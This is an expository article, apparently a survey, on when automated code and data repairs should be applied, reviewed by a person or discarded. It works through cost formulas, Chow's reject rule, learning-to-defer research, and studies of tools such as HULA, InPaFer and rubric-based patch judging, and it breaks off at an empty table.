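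Two studies tested whether models make the same mistakes when they write code. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. They combined the programs in groups of five and took the majority result on each test. This raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent mistakes would have allowed.

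Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents write 48 versions of one program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran them all on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Majority voting still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Comparing models therefore catches many mistakes, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they failed independently.

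Disagreement between models may also become a weaker signal of error as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. If that continues, disagreement will flag a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

A system can detect some mistakes that models share, even without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the method misses any case where both models accept only the false statement.

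Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. An ambiguous bug report led to a faulty patch in one of Google's repairs. The report asked for amounts to appear without decimals when a user chooses to burn points. It didn't mention other amounts, which a person would probably have left alone, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The fix specification named the right function but didn't limit the change to burned points, so the patch matched the specification and scored in the top tenth. At Google, a patch with that score goes to an engineer, who can notice the problem. A system that applied its highest-scoring patches automatically would have shipped this one, and nobody would have found the mistake until a user complained or the patch was picked for a random audit.

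## Which repairs are worth a reviewer's time?

Even with a good estimate of how likely each repair is to be wrong, a system still has to decide whether to apply the repair without review, send it to a reviewer, or discard it. The cheapest option depends on the quantities in the table. The values are illustrative, and costs are in dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
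| *p* | Chance that the repair is wrong | varies |
| *L* | Loss from applying a wrong repair | 100 or 2,000 |
| *G* | Value lost by dropping a correct repair | 100 |
| *c* | Cost of one review | 25 |
| *s* | Reviewer's catch rate | 0.7 |
| *r* | Reviewer's false rejection rate | 0.05 |

A review cost of 25 equals about 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. *G* might be the cost of having her write the fix herself, plus the harm the bug does in the meantime.

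The expected cost of each option is:

- Apply: *pL*
- Discard: (1 − *p*)*G*
- Review: *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*rG*

The downsides of reviewing are the time it takes, the wrong repairs the reviewer misses and the correct ones she rejects. Discarding a wrong repair does no harm here, because it leaves the bug as it was.

| Loss from a wrong repair | Chance it is wrong | Apply | Review | Discard |
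|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | **20** | 35 | 80 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | **42.5** | 50 |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 50 | **20** |
| 2,000 | 1% | **20** | 36 | 99 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | **60** | 95 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 149 | **80** |

Review is cheapest for *p* between 0.40 and 0.56 when *L* is 100, and between about 0.021 and 0.10 when *L* is 2,000.

Repairs are worth reviewing when it is uncertain whether they are right, because review is only useful if it might change the decision. The system can save the reviewer time by applying repairs that are almost certainly right, which she would nearly always approve, and discarding those that are almost certainly wrong.

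The ends of the band come from setting the cost of review equal to the cost of each alternative:

- Lower end: (*c* + *rG*) / (*sL* + *rG*)
- Upper end: ((1 − *r*)*G* − *c*) / ((1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *r*)*G*)

*L* appears only in the denominators, so higher stakes move both ends down. The lower end falls because a dangerous repair needs review even when an error is less likely. The upper end falls because the reviewer misses some mistakes. With *L* at 2,000 and a 20% chance of error, the expected loss from the mistakes she misses is 120, which is more than a correct repair is worth.

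If a wrong change costs 100,000, discarding a proposed change is cheapest whenever its chance of error is above about 0.2%, which is close to a ban on changes. Some companies do ban changes at their busiest times, a practice known as a code freeze. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to block all changes during events like the holiday season and now manages the risk of each change individually. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar plan at Prime Video, Amazon's video service, where a model would clear the safe changes during a freeze and send the risky ones to people. On past data, the model flagged 79% of the risky changes.

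### How much a review can be worth

Review saves the most when applying and discarding cost the same, which happens at *p* = *G*/(*L* + *G*). At that point, a review is worth paying for only if it costs less than:

(*s* − *r*) × *LG*/(*L* + *G*)

That comes to 32.5 when *L* is 100 and about 62 when *L* is 2,000. The value of a review never exceeds (*s* − *r*)*G*, which is 65 here, because the team can always discard the repair without reviewing it. A review that costs 80 is therefore never worthwhile in this example, however much damage the repair could do. It would be worthwhile only if the fix were more valuable or the reviewer more accurate.

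The reviewer's accuracy matters a lot. About a third of the students in the Java experiment caught the wrong suggestion. At that catch rate, a review costing 25 is never worthwhile when *L* is 100. When *L* is 2,000, it is worthwhile only for *p* between about 4.5% and 4.9%, a range too narrow to be useful.

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer can only approve or reject. If she can also refine, she can turn some of the wrong repairs she catches into correct ones, each worth *G*. Suppose she does this for half of them, with an extra $20 of work each time. The band for *L* = 100 then widens from 0.40–0.56 to 0.29–0.72, so it becomes worth sending her more of the repairs that are probably wrong. The band for *L* = 2,000 hardly changes, because the main cost there comes from the wrong repairs she misses.

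### Chow's rule and learning to defer

This kind of calculation goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which deals with programs that recognize patterns, such as printed letters, and may decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, the program declines whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold. Chow proved that no other rule achieves the same error rate while declining fewer cases. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the threshold equals the penalty for declining. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds the condition that the penalty for declining must be larger than the penalty for a right answer and smaller than the penalty for a wrong one.

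For yes-or-no questions, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule as a middle band of probabilities in which the program declines to answer. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the program answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. "Is this repair correct?" is such a question, where "yes" means applying the repair and "no" means discarding it. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the example with *L* = 100 would be Chow's rule, and review would be the best option for *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. Her mistakes shrink the band to 0.40–0.56.

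Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how often the program declines at each threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold from 10% to 11% lets another 200 repairs through. Each has between a 10% and an 11% chance of being wrong, so about 21 are wrong. Adding up the errors from each step gives the total without anyone checking the repairs.

Both results assume that the exact probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that this is rarely true in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. A repair system could similarly set a separate threshold for each type of bug. Google's filter, for instance, helped with null-pointer bugs but not with data races.

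Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case, whoever handles it next. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) replaces that fixed penalty with an expert who can be wrong and is better at some cases than others. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. A model with a 60% chance of being right should defer to an expert with a 70% chance, but not to one with a 50% chance. So uncertainty about a repair isn't enough reason to send it to a person. The allergy conflict, for example, shouldn't go to a database administrator, however uncertain the model's proposed repair is.

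Mozannar and Sontag learn this rule from data by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and training a single network to choose among all of them. Minimizing the number of mistakes directly is too hard computationally, so they minimize a smoother function. They prove that its minimum gives the optimal rule if the data is unlimited and the network can represent any function. They also assume that past cases are available with both the right answer and the expert's decision. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a more general penalty, with a weight on the expert's mistakes plus a fixed amount for asking, which is close to the review formula above.

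In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a network sorted small photos into ten categories and could defer to a simulated annotator built from real people's labels. The annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, but 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. The network classified about half the photos itself and got 99.2% of those right. Together they reached 96.3% accuracy, slightly better than the annotator alone.

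Unlike the annotator, who labels a photo without seeing the network's answer, a code reviewer reads the proposed patch and may find it convincing, so her accuracy depends partly on what the system shows her. Few projects have the necessary data, because most record who approved a patch but not whether the patch was right.

### Asking where the answer helps most

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected reduction in loss from learning an answer before acting. In the example with *L* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, applying and discarding the repair both have an expected loss of 50. A fully reliable answer would remove that loss, so it is worth 50. At *p* = 0.02, applying has an expected loss of only 2, so an answer can't be worth more than 2. An answer about one repair can also help with others.

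Yakout and colleagues used this idea in Guided Data Repair, their system for fixing tables. It first groups edits that put the same value in the same column, such as every edit that changes a town to Michigan City. A user can check such a group quickly because its rows have a lot in common.

The system then ranks the groups. For each edit and each rule, it multiplies the chance that the user will confirm the edit by the number of violations the edit would remove, then divides by the number of rows that would then satisfy the rule. It adds up the results for the group, giving more weight to rules that apply to more rows. In one example, three edits to Michigan City have confirmation chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The rule applies to half of the table, and each edit would remove one violation and leave one row satisfying the rule. The group's score is therefore 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 1.05.

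An edit that the user rejects adds nothing to this score, because rejecting it leaves the database unchanged. The system therefore favors edits that are probably right. That makes sense when edits enter the database only after review, because the data then improves only when a user confirms an edit. A team that applied edits by default would gain more from reviewing the ones that are probably wrong. The score also measures quality by rule violations, so only the estimated chance of confirmation separates a correct edit from one that merely satisfies the rules.

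Within a group, the system shows the most uncertain edits first, because it learns the most from the user's answers to those. For each column, it trains ten decision trees to predict whether the user will confirm an edit, reject it or keep the old value. The more the trees' predictions differ, the earlier the edit appears. The trees can pick up patterns in the mistakes, for instance that one source of records usually has the wrong town but the right zip code. When the user is satisfied with the predictions, she can let the system apply them to the rest of the group.

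Yakout and colleagues tested the system on the table of hospital visits mentioned earlier, whose real errors they had corrected by hand, and on census data with planted errors. Each table had at least 20,000 rows. About 1,000 checks gave 94% of the possible improvement on the census table and slightly less on the hospital table. On the hospital table, the system matched a fully automatic method after checks equal in number to about 10% of the faulty rows.

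The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the decision trees, quality improved more slowly than with any version that learned from answers. Without the groups, asking about the most uncertain edits worked just as well on the hospital table until about 70% of the improvement had been made, after which further answers helped little. The ranking of groups clearly beat taking the largest group first on the hospital table, but it made less difference on the census table, where the groups were similar in size and most suggestions were right. A careful ranking is therefore most useful when the candidates differ a lot.

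The ranking treats the edits in a group as independent because there would otherwise be too many combinations to calculate. The experiments also count every check as equal work, so they don't show how much time grouping saves.

Pachera, Bonifati and Mauri (2027) extend the approach to graphs in *Budgeted Interactive Property Graph Repair with Graph Neural Networks*, due to appear at the SIGMOD database conference. Their system learns to estimate how difficult each repair is and divides a limited budget between automatic repair and questions to people. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to what to ask people about, because a hard repair to an unimportant record may not be worth a question.

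### When the hours are fixed

Many teams have limited review hours each week and have to choose which repairs to spend them on. Developers already do this informally. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 40% reported prioritizing their review queue by factors like risk, importance and deadlines, and 36% use risk to decide how closely to read a change.

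When review hours are fixed, it is best to rank repairs by expected gain per minute of review. The gain is the loss from applying or discarding the repair without review, whichever is smaller, minus the expected loss from mistakes that remain after review. The table uses the same *G*, *s* and *r* as before.

| Patch | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Minutes to review | Gain from review | Gain per minute |
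|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a settings page | 30% | 100 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Change to payment code | 5% | 2,000 | 30 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Large rewrite of a report | 50% | 100 | 60 | 32.5 | 0.5 |
| Patch that looks hopeless | 80% | 100 | 10 | −5 | −0.5 |

In an hour, a reviewer could gain $210 by reading twelve patches like the first, about $120 by reading two like the second, or $32.50 by reading one like the third. If she started with the patches most likely to be wrong, she would begin with the hopeless one, which the system should discard. If an hour of review costs $100, a team that could buy more time should buy it for patches like the first two but not for the rewrite.

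Good evidence supports taking reading time into account. In *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors*, Guo, Shepperd and Li (2024) compared ways of ranking files and code changes for inspection, using 72 datasets and 16 prediction methods. They assumed that an inspector could read 20% of the lines. Ranking by the probability of a defect found 15% of the defective items on average. Dividing that probability by the number of lines in the item raised the figure to 59%.

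Much of the improvement comes from reading short items first. A baseline that ignores the probabilities and sorts only by size found 63%, about the same as the best prediction method. But these scores count every defective item equally, so finding ten trivial bugs in short files would score higher than finding one serious bug in a long file. Inspectors would also read about 13 clean items before the first defect when ranking by probability per line, compared with about 2 when ranking by probability alone.

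Meta has tested ranking its own code changes by risk. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes models that predict which changes will cause a severe fault for users, so that the company can hold those changes back at sensitive times. Holding back a random 10% of changes would stop about 10% of the severe faults. Holding back the riskiest 10% stopped 28% with the existing statistical model and about 42% with a language model trained for the purpose.

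The benefit of holding back more changes fell quickly after that. With the language models, the riskiest 5% of changes accounted for about 26% of severe faults, the next 5% for about 16%, and the next 40% for about 46%. Per change, the last group contained less than a quarter as many severe faults as the first. If Meta had reviewers read the riskiest 10% of changes instead of blocking them, and the reviewers caught 70% of the severe faults in those changes, they would stop about 30% of all severe faults.

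When many repairs are waiting for review, each new one also delays the others. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that earlier work on deferral assumed a fixed penalty and an immediate answer, and they add a queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate how a queue changes the threshold for deferring. Their main experiment assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and 0.25 to a review, the same ratio as 100 to 25 in the example above. With a perfect expert and no waiting, the system should defer whenever the chance of error is above 25%. But their expert has only a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round, and each waiting case adds a penalty of 0.03 per round. This raises the threshold to at least 31%, even when the queue is empty, and it rises further as the backlog grows.

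A long queue can also make the reviewer less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as varying with the amount of work already done, so the system can account for fatigue when it decides what to defer. Fatigue lowers *s* in the cost formula, which narrows the band.

### When the numbers are guesses

The calculation depends on the estimated chance of error, *p*, which can be badly off. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, predicted an average success rate of 73%, more than double the actual 35%. A system that trusted this prediction would use *p* = 0.27 and apply the patches when *L* is 100. At the actual *p* of 0.65, applying them would cost 65 per patch, while discarding them, the lowest-cost option, would cost 35.

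An error in an estimate changes the decision only if it moves the estimate past either end of the band. For a repair with a 5% chance of being wrong, review is the best choice for any *L* between 850 and 4,350. A team that estimates *L* at 2,000 could be off by a factor of two in either direction and still choose correctly.

Ranking is more fragile, because small errors can change the order. Guo and colleagues show how this happens when most probabilities are close to zero. If a model estimates a 1% chance of a defect instead of 2%, the file's score per line is halved, which can push a short file behind a very long one. They therefore rescale all the probabilities to between 5% and 100%. This turns 1% and 2% into 5.95% and 6.9%, so the two scores differ by 16% instead of by a factor of two. Rescaling raised the share of defective items found only slightly, from 59% to 60.5%. The adjusted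 numbers are useful only for ranking. A team that used them as *p* in the cost formula would greatly overestimate the risk of its safest repairs.

Review time is hard to predict too. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) predicted quite accurately whether a project would accept a pull request, using information available at submission. They were much less successful at predicting the number of comments or the time to merge, which probably depend on who is available and how the team works. Neither figure measures how many minutes a reviewer spends reading, and an accepted pull request isn't necessarily correct.

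A team can improve its estimates by comparing them with what reviewers find, but this teaches it nothing about the repairs it applies without review. Saketos and colleagues studied this problem using exam questions and small Qwen models, with an expert who was always right. The system's confidence was the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer. On medical questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. A policy that relied on the confidence score without adjusting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best learning method. The same policy did much better on mathematics questions, where the score was more informative.

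Learning from the average of past reviews can also fail. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to go well, the system stops deferring those cases and never gets the further reviews that could correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method avoids this by using the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far, so the system keeps deferring cases until it has enough evidence.

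A team reviewing patches could make the same mistake. Suppose it stops checking one-line patches after 20 in a row turn out to be correct. If 5% of such patches are wrong, 20 in a row will be correct 36% of the time. When a wrong patch costs 2,000, a 5% chance of error is well inside the band where review is cheapest, but the team would no longer be checking the patches that could reveal that error rate.

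## Should the person approve, choose, edit or answer a question?

Once a system has picked a repair for review, it must select what kind of input to request from the reviewer. Suppose the repair is the patch `b == c` from the triangle example, which passes both tests but makes the program classify a triangle with sides 3, 2, 2 as equilateral. The system could request any of five kinds of input.

| What the system asks for | What the reviewer has to do | What she can achieve |
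|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | Work out whether the patch is correct | She can block the patch, but the original bug stays |
| A choice among candidates | Compare several patches | She can fix the bug if a correct patch is on the list |
| An edit | Find the mistake and correct it | She can fix the bug by adding `a == b` |
| Better criteria | Work out what every correct patch must do | She can rule out this patch and others with the same fault, but the program still has to write a correct one |
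| An answer to a question | Say what 3, 2, 2 should return | She can supply a missing fact without reading any code |

### Approving a repair, or the plan for one

Approval suits repairs that a person can check much faster than make. A clerk with a customer's letter in front of her can confirm the proposed correction "Westville" in seconds, but checking a patch to unfamiliar code can take as long as fixing the bug.

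Approval also takes less time if it comes earlier, when there is less to read. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a tool Atlassian built into Jira, its work-tracking software. An engineer picks a task, and a model lists the files to change and drafts a plan for each. She can edit the list and the plan, or give instructions and have the model try again. Once she approves the plan, the model writes the code. She reviews that too, then opens a pull request for her colleagues.

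The engineers had good reason to check HULA's plans. Without human help, HULA named exactly the right files for 84% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified but for only 15% of a sample of Atlassian's own tasks. Atlassian's task descriptions were about a quarter as long as SWE-bench's, and its teams settle many details in meetings and chats, so an engineer who took part can supply details the description leaves out.

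Over two months in 2024, engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks, which included new features as well as bug fixes.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| The engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| The engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| The team merged it | 56 | 59% |

Only 8% of the tasks ended in merged code. An approved plan was a weak sign of success, since only 13% of approved plans led to merged code. The largest drop came once the engineer could see the code, when 281 tasks went no further. In a survey of 109 users, 33% agreed that the code solved their task, but 61% agreed that it was easy to understand and modify. Engineers could also copy the code to their own branch and rework it there, so the 25% may understate how useful it was.

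The study had no comparison group that skipped the plan stage, so we can't tell how many bad patches the plan review prevented. HULA ran on GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* gives a later total of about 900 merged pull requests.

Atlassian has since made the plan review optional. In its newer coding agent, it puts more effort into the task description, prompting the user to add details such as file paths and code snippets. It has also announced agents that pick up well-defined tasks by themselves and open pull requests ready for review. For those tasks, a person doesn't check anything until the code is finished.

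### Choosing among patches

A reviewer can choose a correct patch only if the list contains one. Longer lists are more likely to contain one, but they take longer to read. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (Liang, Ji and colleagues) reports that pooling the output of 13 repair tools gave correct patches for 76 Java bugs, compared with 34 for the best single tool. For 36 of those 76 bugs, the pool also contained wrong patches that passed the tests.

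InPaFer, a 2021 tool, helps a developer shorten a list of candidate patches by answering yes-or-no questions. It runs the failing test under each patch and compares which function the patch changes, which lines run, and what values the variables take. For one bug in a function that calculates variance, two wrong patches made the failing test run a line that sets the variance to zero, while the correct patch didn't. InPaFer asks whether that line should run in this test. A developer who answers no eliminates both wrong patches without judging either one.

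In a simulation with 88 bugs and error-free answers, the questions removed every wrong patch for 42 bugs, some for 25 and none for 21. The median number of questions was 2.2, and the median number of patches per bug was seven. The questions couldn't separate a right patch from a wrong one when both behaved identically in the failing test.

Liang and colleagues then gave four bugs to 30 computer science students, with a limit of 30 minutes per bug. Ten students worked on each bug in each condition. The table shows how many fixed it.

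| Bug | No patches | List of patches | List with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 of 26 patches correct) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 (1 of 48 correct) | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 (none of 8 correct) | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 (none of 24 correct) | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Total, out of 40 | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Students who had the questions fixed 62.5% more bugs than students without patches, and took 25% less time. The list alone helped much less. Many students wrote the final fix themselves but said the questions helped them understand the bug. In a second study, which included eight professional developers, people using InPaFer fixed 37 of 40 bugs, while people who had a ranked list of suspicious lines fixed 27.

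The choice of bugs probably favored the tool. For three of the four bugs, correct answers remove every wrong patch, which was true of fewer than half the bugs in the simulation.

### Asking what the program should do

InPaFer's questions are about how the code should run, so the person answering has to understand the code. Questions can also be about what the program is for. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes AdverIntent-Agent, which proposes three interpretations of what a faulty function should do and writes tests and patches for each.

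In one example, a function should return 1 for the text "aBCdEf" but returns 0. It might be meant to count all capital vowels, or only those in every other position starting with the first. Both readings give 1 for this text, so a patch for either would pass the test. For "AeioOU", however, the first reading gives 3 and the second gives 2. A developer who knows the function's purpose can identify the right reading by saying which answer is correct.

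On 300 real Java bugs, the system's first reading matched the developers' intent in 62.0% of cases, and at least one of the three did in 81.7%. For the other 18.3%, a developer choosing from the list would have had no right answer. In a quarter of the cases all three readings matched, so they weren't real alternatives and a choice between them would have wasted her time. (A model made these comparisons, so the percentages are approximate.)

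A correct reading also doesn't guarantee a correct patch. The system found a correct reading for 245 of the 300 bugs but correctly repaired only 43, up from 36 when it used just the first reading. It ran on GPT-4o, and a current model would probably turn more of the correct readings into working code. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers choose among the readings, but they didn't test this with developers.

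A question is suitable when the repair depends on a fact the system can't find. For the allergy conflict, a useful question for the patient or the doctor is whether the patient has ever reacted to the ingredient. A specific question also avoids the problem in Tang and colleagues' experiment, where people often rejected a wrong plan without stating the fact that would have corrected it.

### Correcting the criteria once

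A reviewer who corrects the criteria can influence every patch for the same bug. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google on bugs reported by sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for errors such as reading a variable before it has a value.

To measure how well people agree, three of the researchers each wrote a rubric (a list of requirements for a valid fix) and used it to judge 52 patches for five bugs. Every patch passed the test that had exposed its bug. The researchers' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance), was only 0.31. When each researcher judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric, agreement with their own earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. When two researchers used the same rubric, their agreement ranged from 0.53 to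 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore came from different criteria, such as whether to tolerate unnecessary changes.

The main study covered 50 bugs and had three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the bug report and the known fix, and drafted a rubric with the cause of the bug, the requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable patches.
2. One developer edited the draft and gave reasons for each change, and a second developer confirmed the edits.
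3. Gemini judged each patch as valid or invalid, using the edited rubric.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts. The median edit was 14% of the draft's length, and the largest was 70%. They deleted material from 39 drafts, reworded 14 and added something to only 3. In 31 drafts, they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that the change must be minimal. Ten drafts required details of the known fix that another correct patch could handle differently, and nine contained factual errors, such as a wrong cause. The remaining edits clarified the scope of the fix (six drafts) or made the rubrics consistent (five).

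To test the judge, three researchers rated 115 patches for 48 of the bugs, using the edited rubrics. All three agreed on 81 patches and settled the other 34 by discussion. The table compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge had | Patches | Kappa | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
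| Edited rubric | All 115 | 0.57 | 69% | 7% |
| Unedited rubric | All 115 | 0.38 | 73% | 34% |
| Known fix, no rubric | All 115 | 0.39 | 59% | 16% |
| Edited rubric | 81 unanimous | 0.75 | 83% | 6% |
| Unedited rubric | 81 unanimous | 0.52 | 80% | 29% |
| Known fix, no rubric | 81 unanimous | 0.44 | 59% | 11% |

Editing the rubric helped mainly by making the judge reject fewer correct patches. The share of wrong patches it caught hardly changed. This fits the edits, since people mostly deleted unnecessary requirements. Even with the edited rubric, the judge caught only 11 of the 25 wrong patches among the 34 disputed ones, so the disputed patches most need human review.

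Reviewing criteria instead of patches could save a lot of reading when one bug has many candidate patches. Google's repair agent made 20 patches for each of the 50 bugs, and 504 of them passed the test. Instead of doing a first reading of all 504, developers edited 50 rubrics, with two developers on each, and the judge rejected 219 patches. There may be no saving when each bug has only one patch. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how long the editing took.

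The main limitation is that the model needs the known fix to draft the rubric, and a new bug doesn't have one. The method therefore suits testing a repair tool on old bugs. For new bugs, the nearest equivalent is the fix specification in Google's abstain-and-filter system, which a model writes without seeing the real fix. Nobody has tested what happens when a developer edits that specification, but the case of the burned points suggests editing could help. Adding a requirement to leave all other amounts unchanged would have given the judge a basis for rejecting the faulty patch.

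Sharing criteria also spreads any mistakes in them. The judge rejected five patches for supposed compilation errors, although they had compiled and passed the test, because the rubric required additions they didn't need. The human raters used the same rubrics, so a rubric error could mislead both them and the judge and still count as agreement. About 61% of the 219 rejections were for breaking a specific requirement, often one about style or design, so some of those patches may have been correct repairs.

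### Keeping the good part of a failed repair

Rejecting a repair discards whatever was right in it. To find out how much is right, Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, split repairs into two parts, which records to change and how to change them. In their traffic task, a table lists the number of trips between pairs of places, and a simulator uses it to calculate the number of vehicles on each road. Ye and Hu multiplied some trip numbers by a fixed factor. A model was given the resulting changes in the vehicle counts and had to work out which trip numbers to correct and by how much.

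They measured success by the recovery rate:

*R* = (error before the repair − error after it) / (error before the repair − error after the right repair)

A rate of 1 matches the right repair, 0 means no improvement, and a negative rate means that the repair made things worse.

In 54 repairs, the models had found only a few of the affected records, and the average recovery rate was 0.11. Searching for the best multiplier for those same records raised the rate to 0.44, while applying the model's own multiplier to the right records raised it to 0.79. These repairs had mostly failed because of the choice of records, and the multipliers were worth keeping.

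Ye and Hu also tried recombining parts without using the right answer. Three models each made two proposals for the same fault. For each model, they swapped parts between the two proposals to create two more candidates, ran all four, and picked the best using half of the road sensors. On the other half, the average recovery rate was 0.616, compared with 0.580 for picking the better of the two original proposals.

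That gain is small and came from only 16 of 72 trials, with no difference in the other 56. The recombination test covered four planted faults in one simulated road network, and it needed twice as many simulation runs. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether a reviewer could tell which part of a repair was sound. It does give a reason to look for a sound part before rejecting a repair. InPaFer's third bug gives a similar reason for code repairs. All eight patches were wrong, but they contained part of the right answer, and several students said the patches showed them which function to call.

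Correcting only one part of a repair can also make it worse. In a database version of the task, replacing the proposed change with the right one made 17 of 108 repairs worse. All 17 included rows that weren't faulty. In one case, DeepSeek-Flash had cut the amounts in a whole category by 7.7%, when the fault affected only some of those rows and called for a cut of 25.4%. Using the right percentage would fix the faulty rows but do more damage to the others. A reviewer who spots a wrong number should check which rows it applies to before correcting it.

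An edit in one place may require changes elsewhere. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tested whether models can carry a person's local change through the rest of a document, such as an invoice or a software configuration. Six small and mid-sized models made exactly the right set of changes in 68% to 93% of cases, and most of their errors were missed edits. An edited repair therefore needs to go through the automatic checks again.

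Editing suits patches that are almost correct, where the reviewer can see what is wrong. If she has to rewrite most of the patch, she may be better off starting from the original code.

### Does the draft influence the person who edits it?

The main objection to editing is anchoring, where a person's answer stays too close to the one she saw first. Anchoring is related to automation bias, but it can affect even someone who is already correcting mistakes in the draft.

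*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) looked at beginners editing AI-written audio descriptions, which narrate films for blind viewers. One participant added an action missing from the draft of a scene from *Tangled*, but kept the draft's "the woman" instead of naming Rapunzel. Most editors also missed some subtle errors, especially about where things were.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), expert writers changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average. They may have anchored on the AI text, or it may have needed less work. Writers with doctorates changed the AI-written abstracts more than the human-written ones, which suggests that expertise offers some protection against anchoring. But when two education researchers edited a model's revisions to their codebook, the result was no more accurate than the model's own version.

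The best evidence against the objection comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in health care, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. A clinician who was in the room can check the note against her memory, but a maintainer reading a patch to unfamiliar code has no such memory. Even in medicine, omissions were harder to notice than errors, and editing a note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations.

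For code, the effect of wrong patches seems to depend on what they contain. In the InPaFer study, seeing only wrong patches cut the number of students who fixed the fourth bug from 10 to 5, where the patches contained meaningless code. On the third bug, where the patches contained useful hints, the number rose from 5 to 8, although with ten students per group that could be chance. When students also had the questions, 9 fixed the fourth bug and 10 fixed the third. Having to decide how the program should behave may have made them rely less on the patches.

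The way a tool presents its suggestions also affects how much people change. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with comments attached to specific passages of a writer's own text. With attached comments, writers pasted fewer words and changed less of the document, and the quality of their revisions was about the same. A repair tool could mark the suspicious line and explain the problem before offering a complete patch.

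The tool could also ask the reviewer what she expects before showing her anything. If she answers that sides 3, 2, 2 should return 2, the tool can run `b == c` on them and show her that it returns 1. She would then start her edit from a known failure, however convincing the patch looks. No study has yet tested this order with patches written by current models.

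## What does review cost, and who pays for it?

The $25 price of a 15-minute review covers only the reading and testing, and other people bear many of the remaining costs.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and testing | A maintainer reads a patch while the project's machines run its tests | The maintainer and the project |
| Waiting | A correct fix sits in a queue while the bug stays live | Users and the contributor |
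| Interruptions | The contributor replies two days later, and the maintainer has to recall what the patch did | Both of them |
| Wrong rejections | A maintainer closes a correct fix | Users and the contributor |
| Loss of trust | A maintainer stops giving strangers' patches a fair reading, or contributors stop sending them | The project, later on |

### How many minutes does a review take?

Few studies measure how long reviewers spend on a patch. Time to merge, one of the proxies that Pansuriya and colleagues used, is a poor substitute because people may have spent only ten minutes reviewing a patch that merged after two days. The best available measurements come from experiments on related tasks.

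| Task | Average time | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
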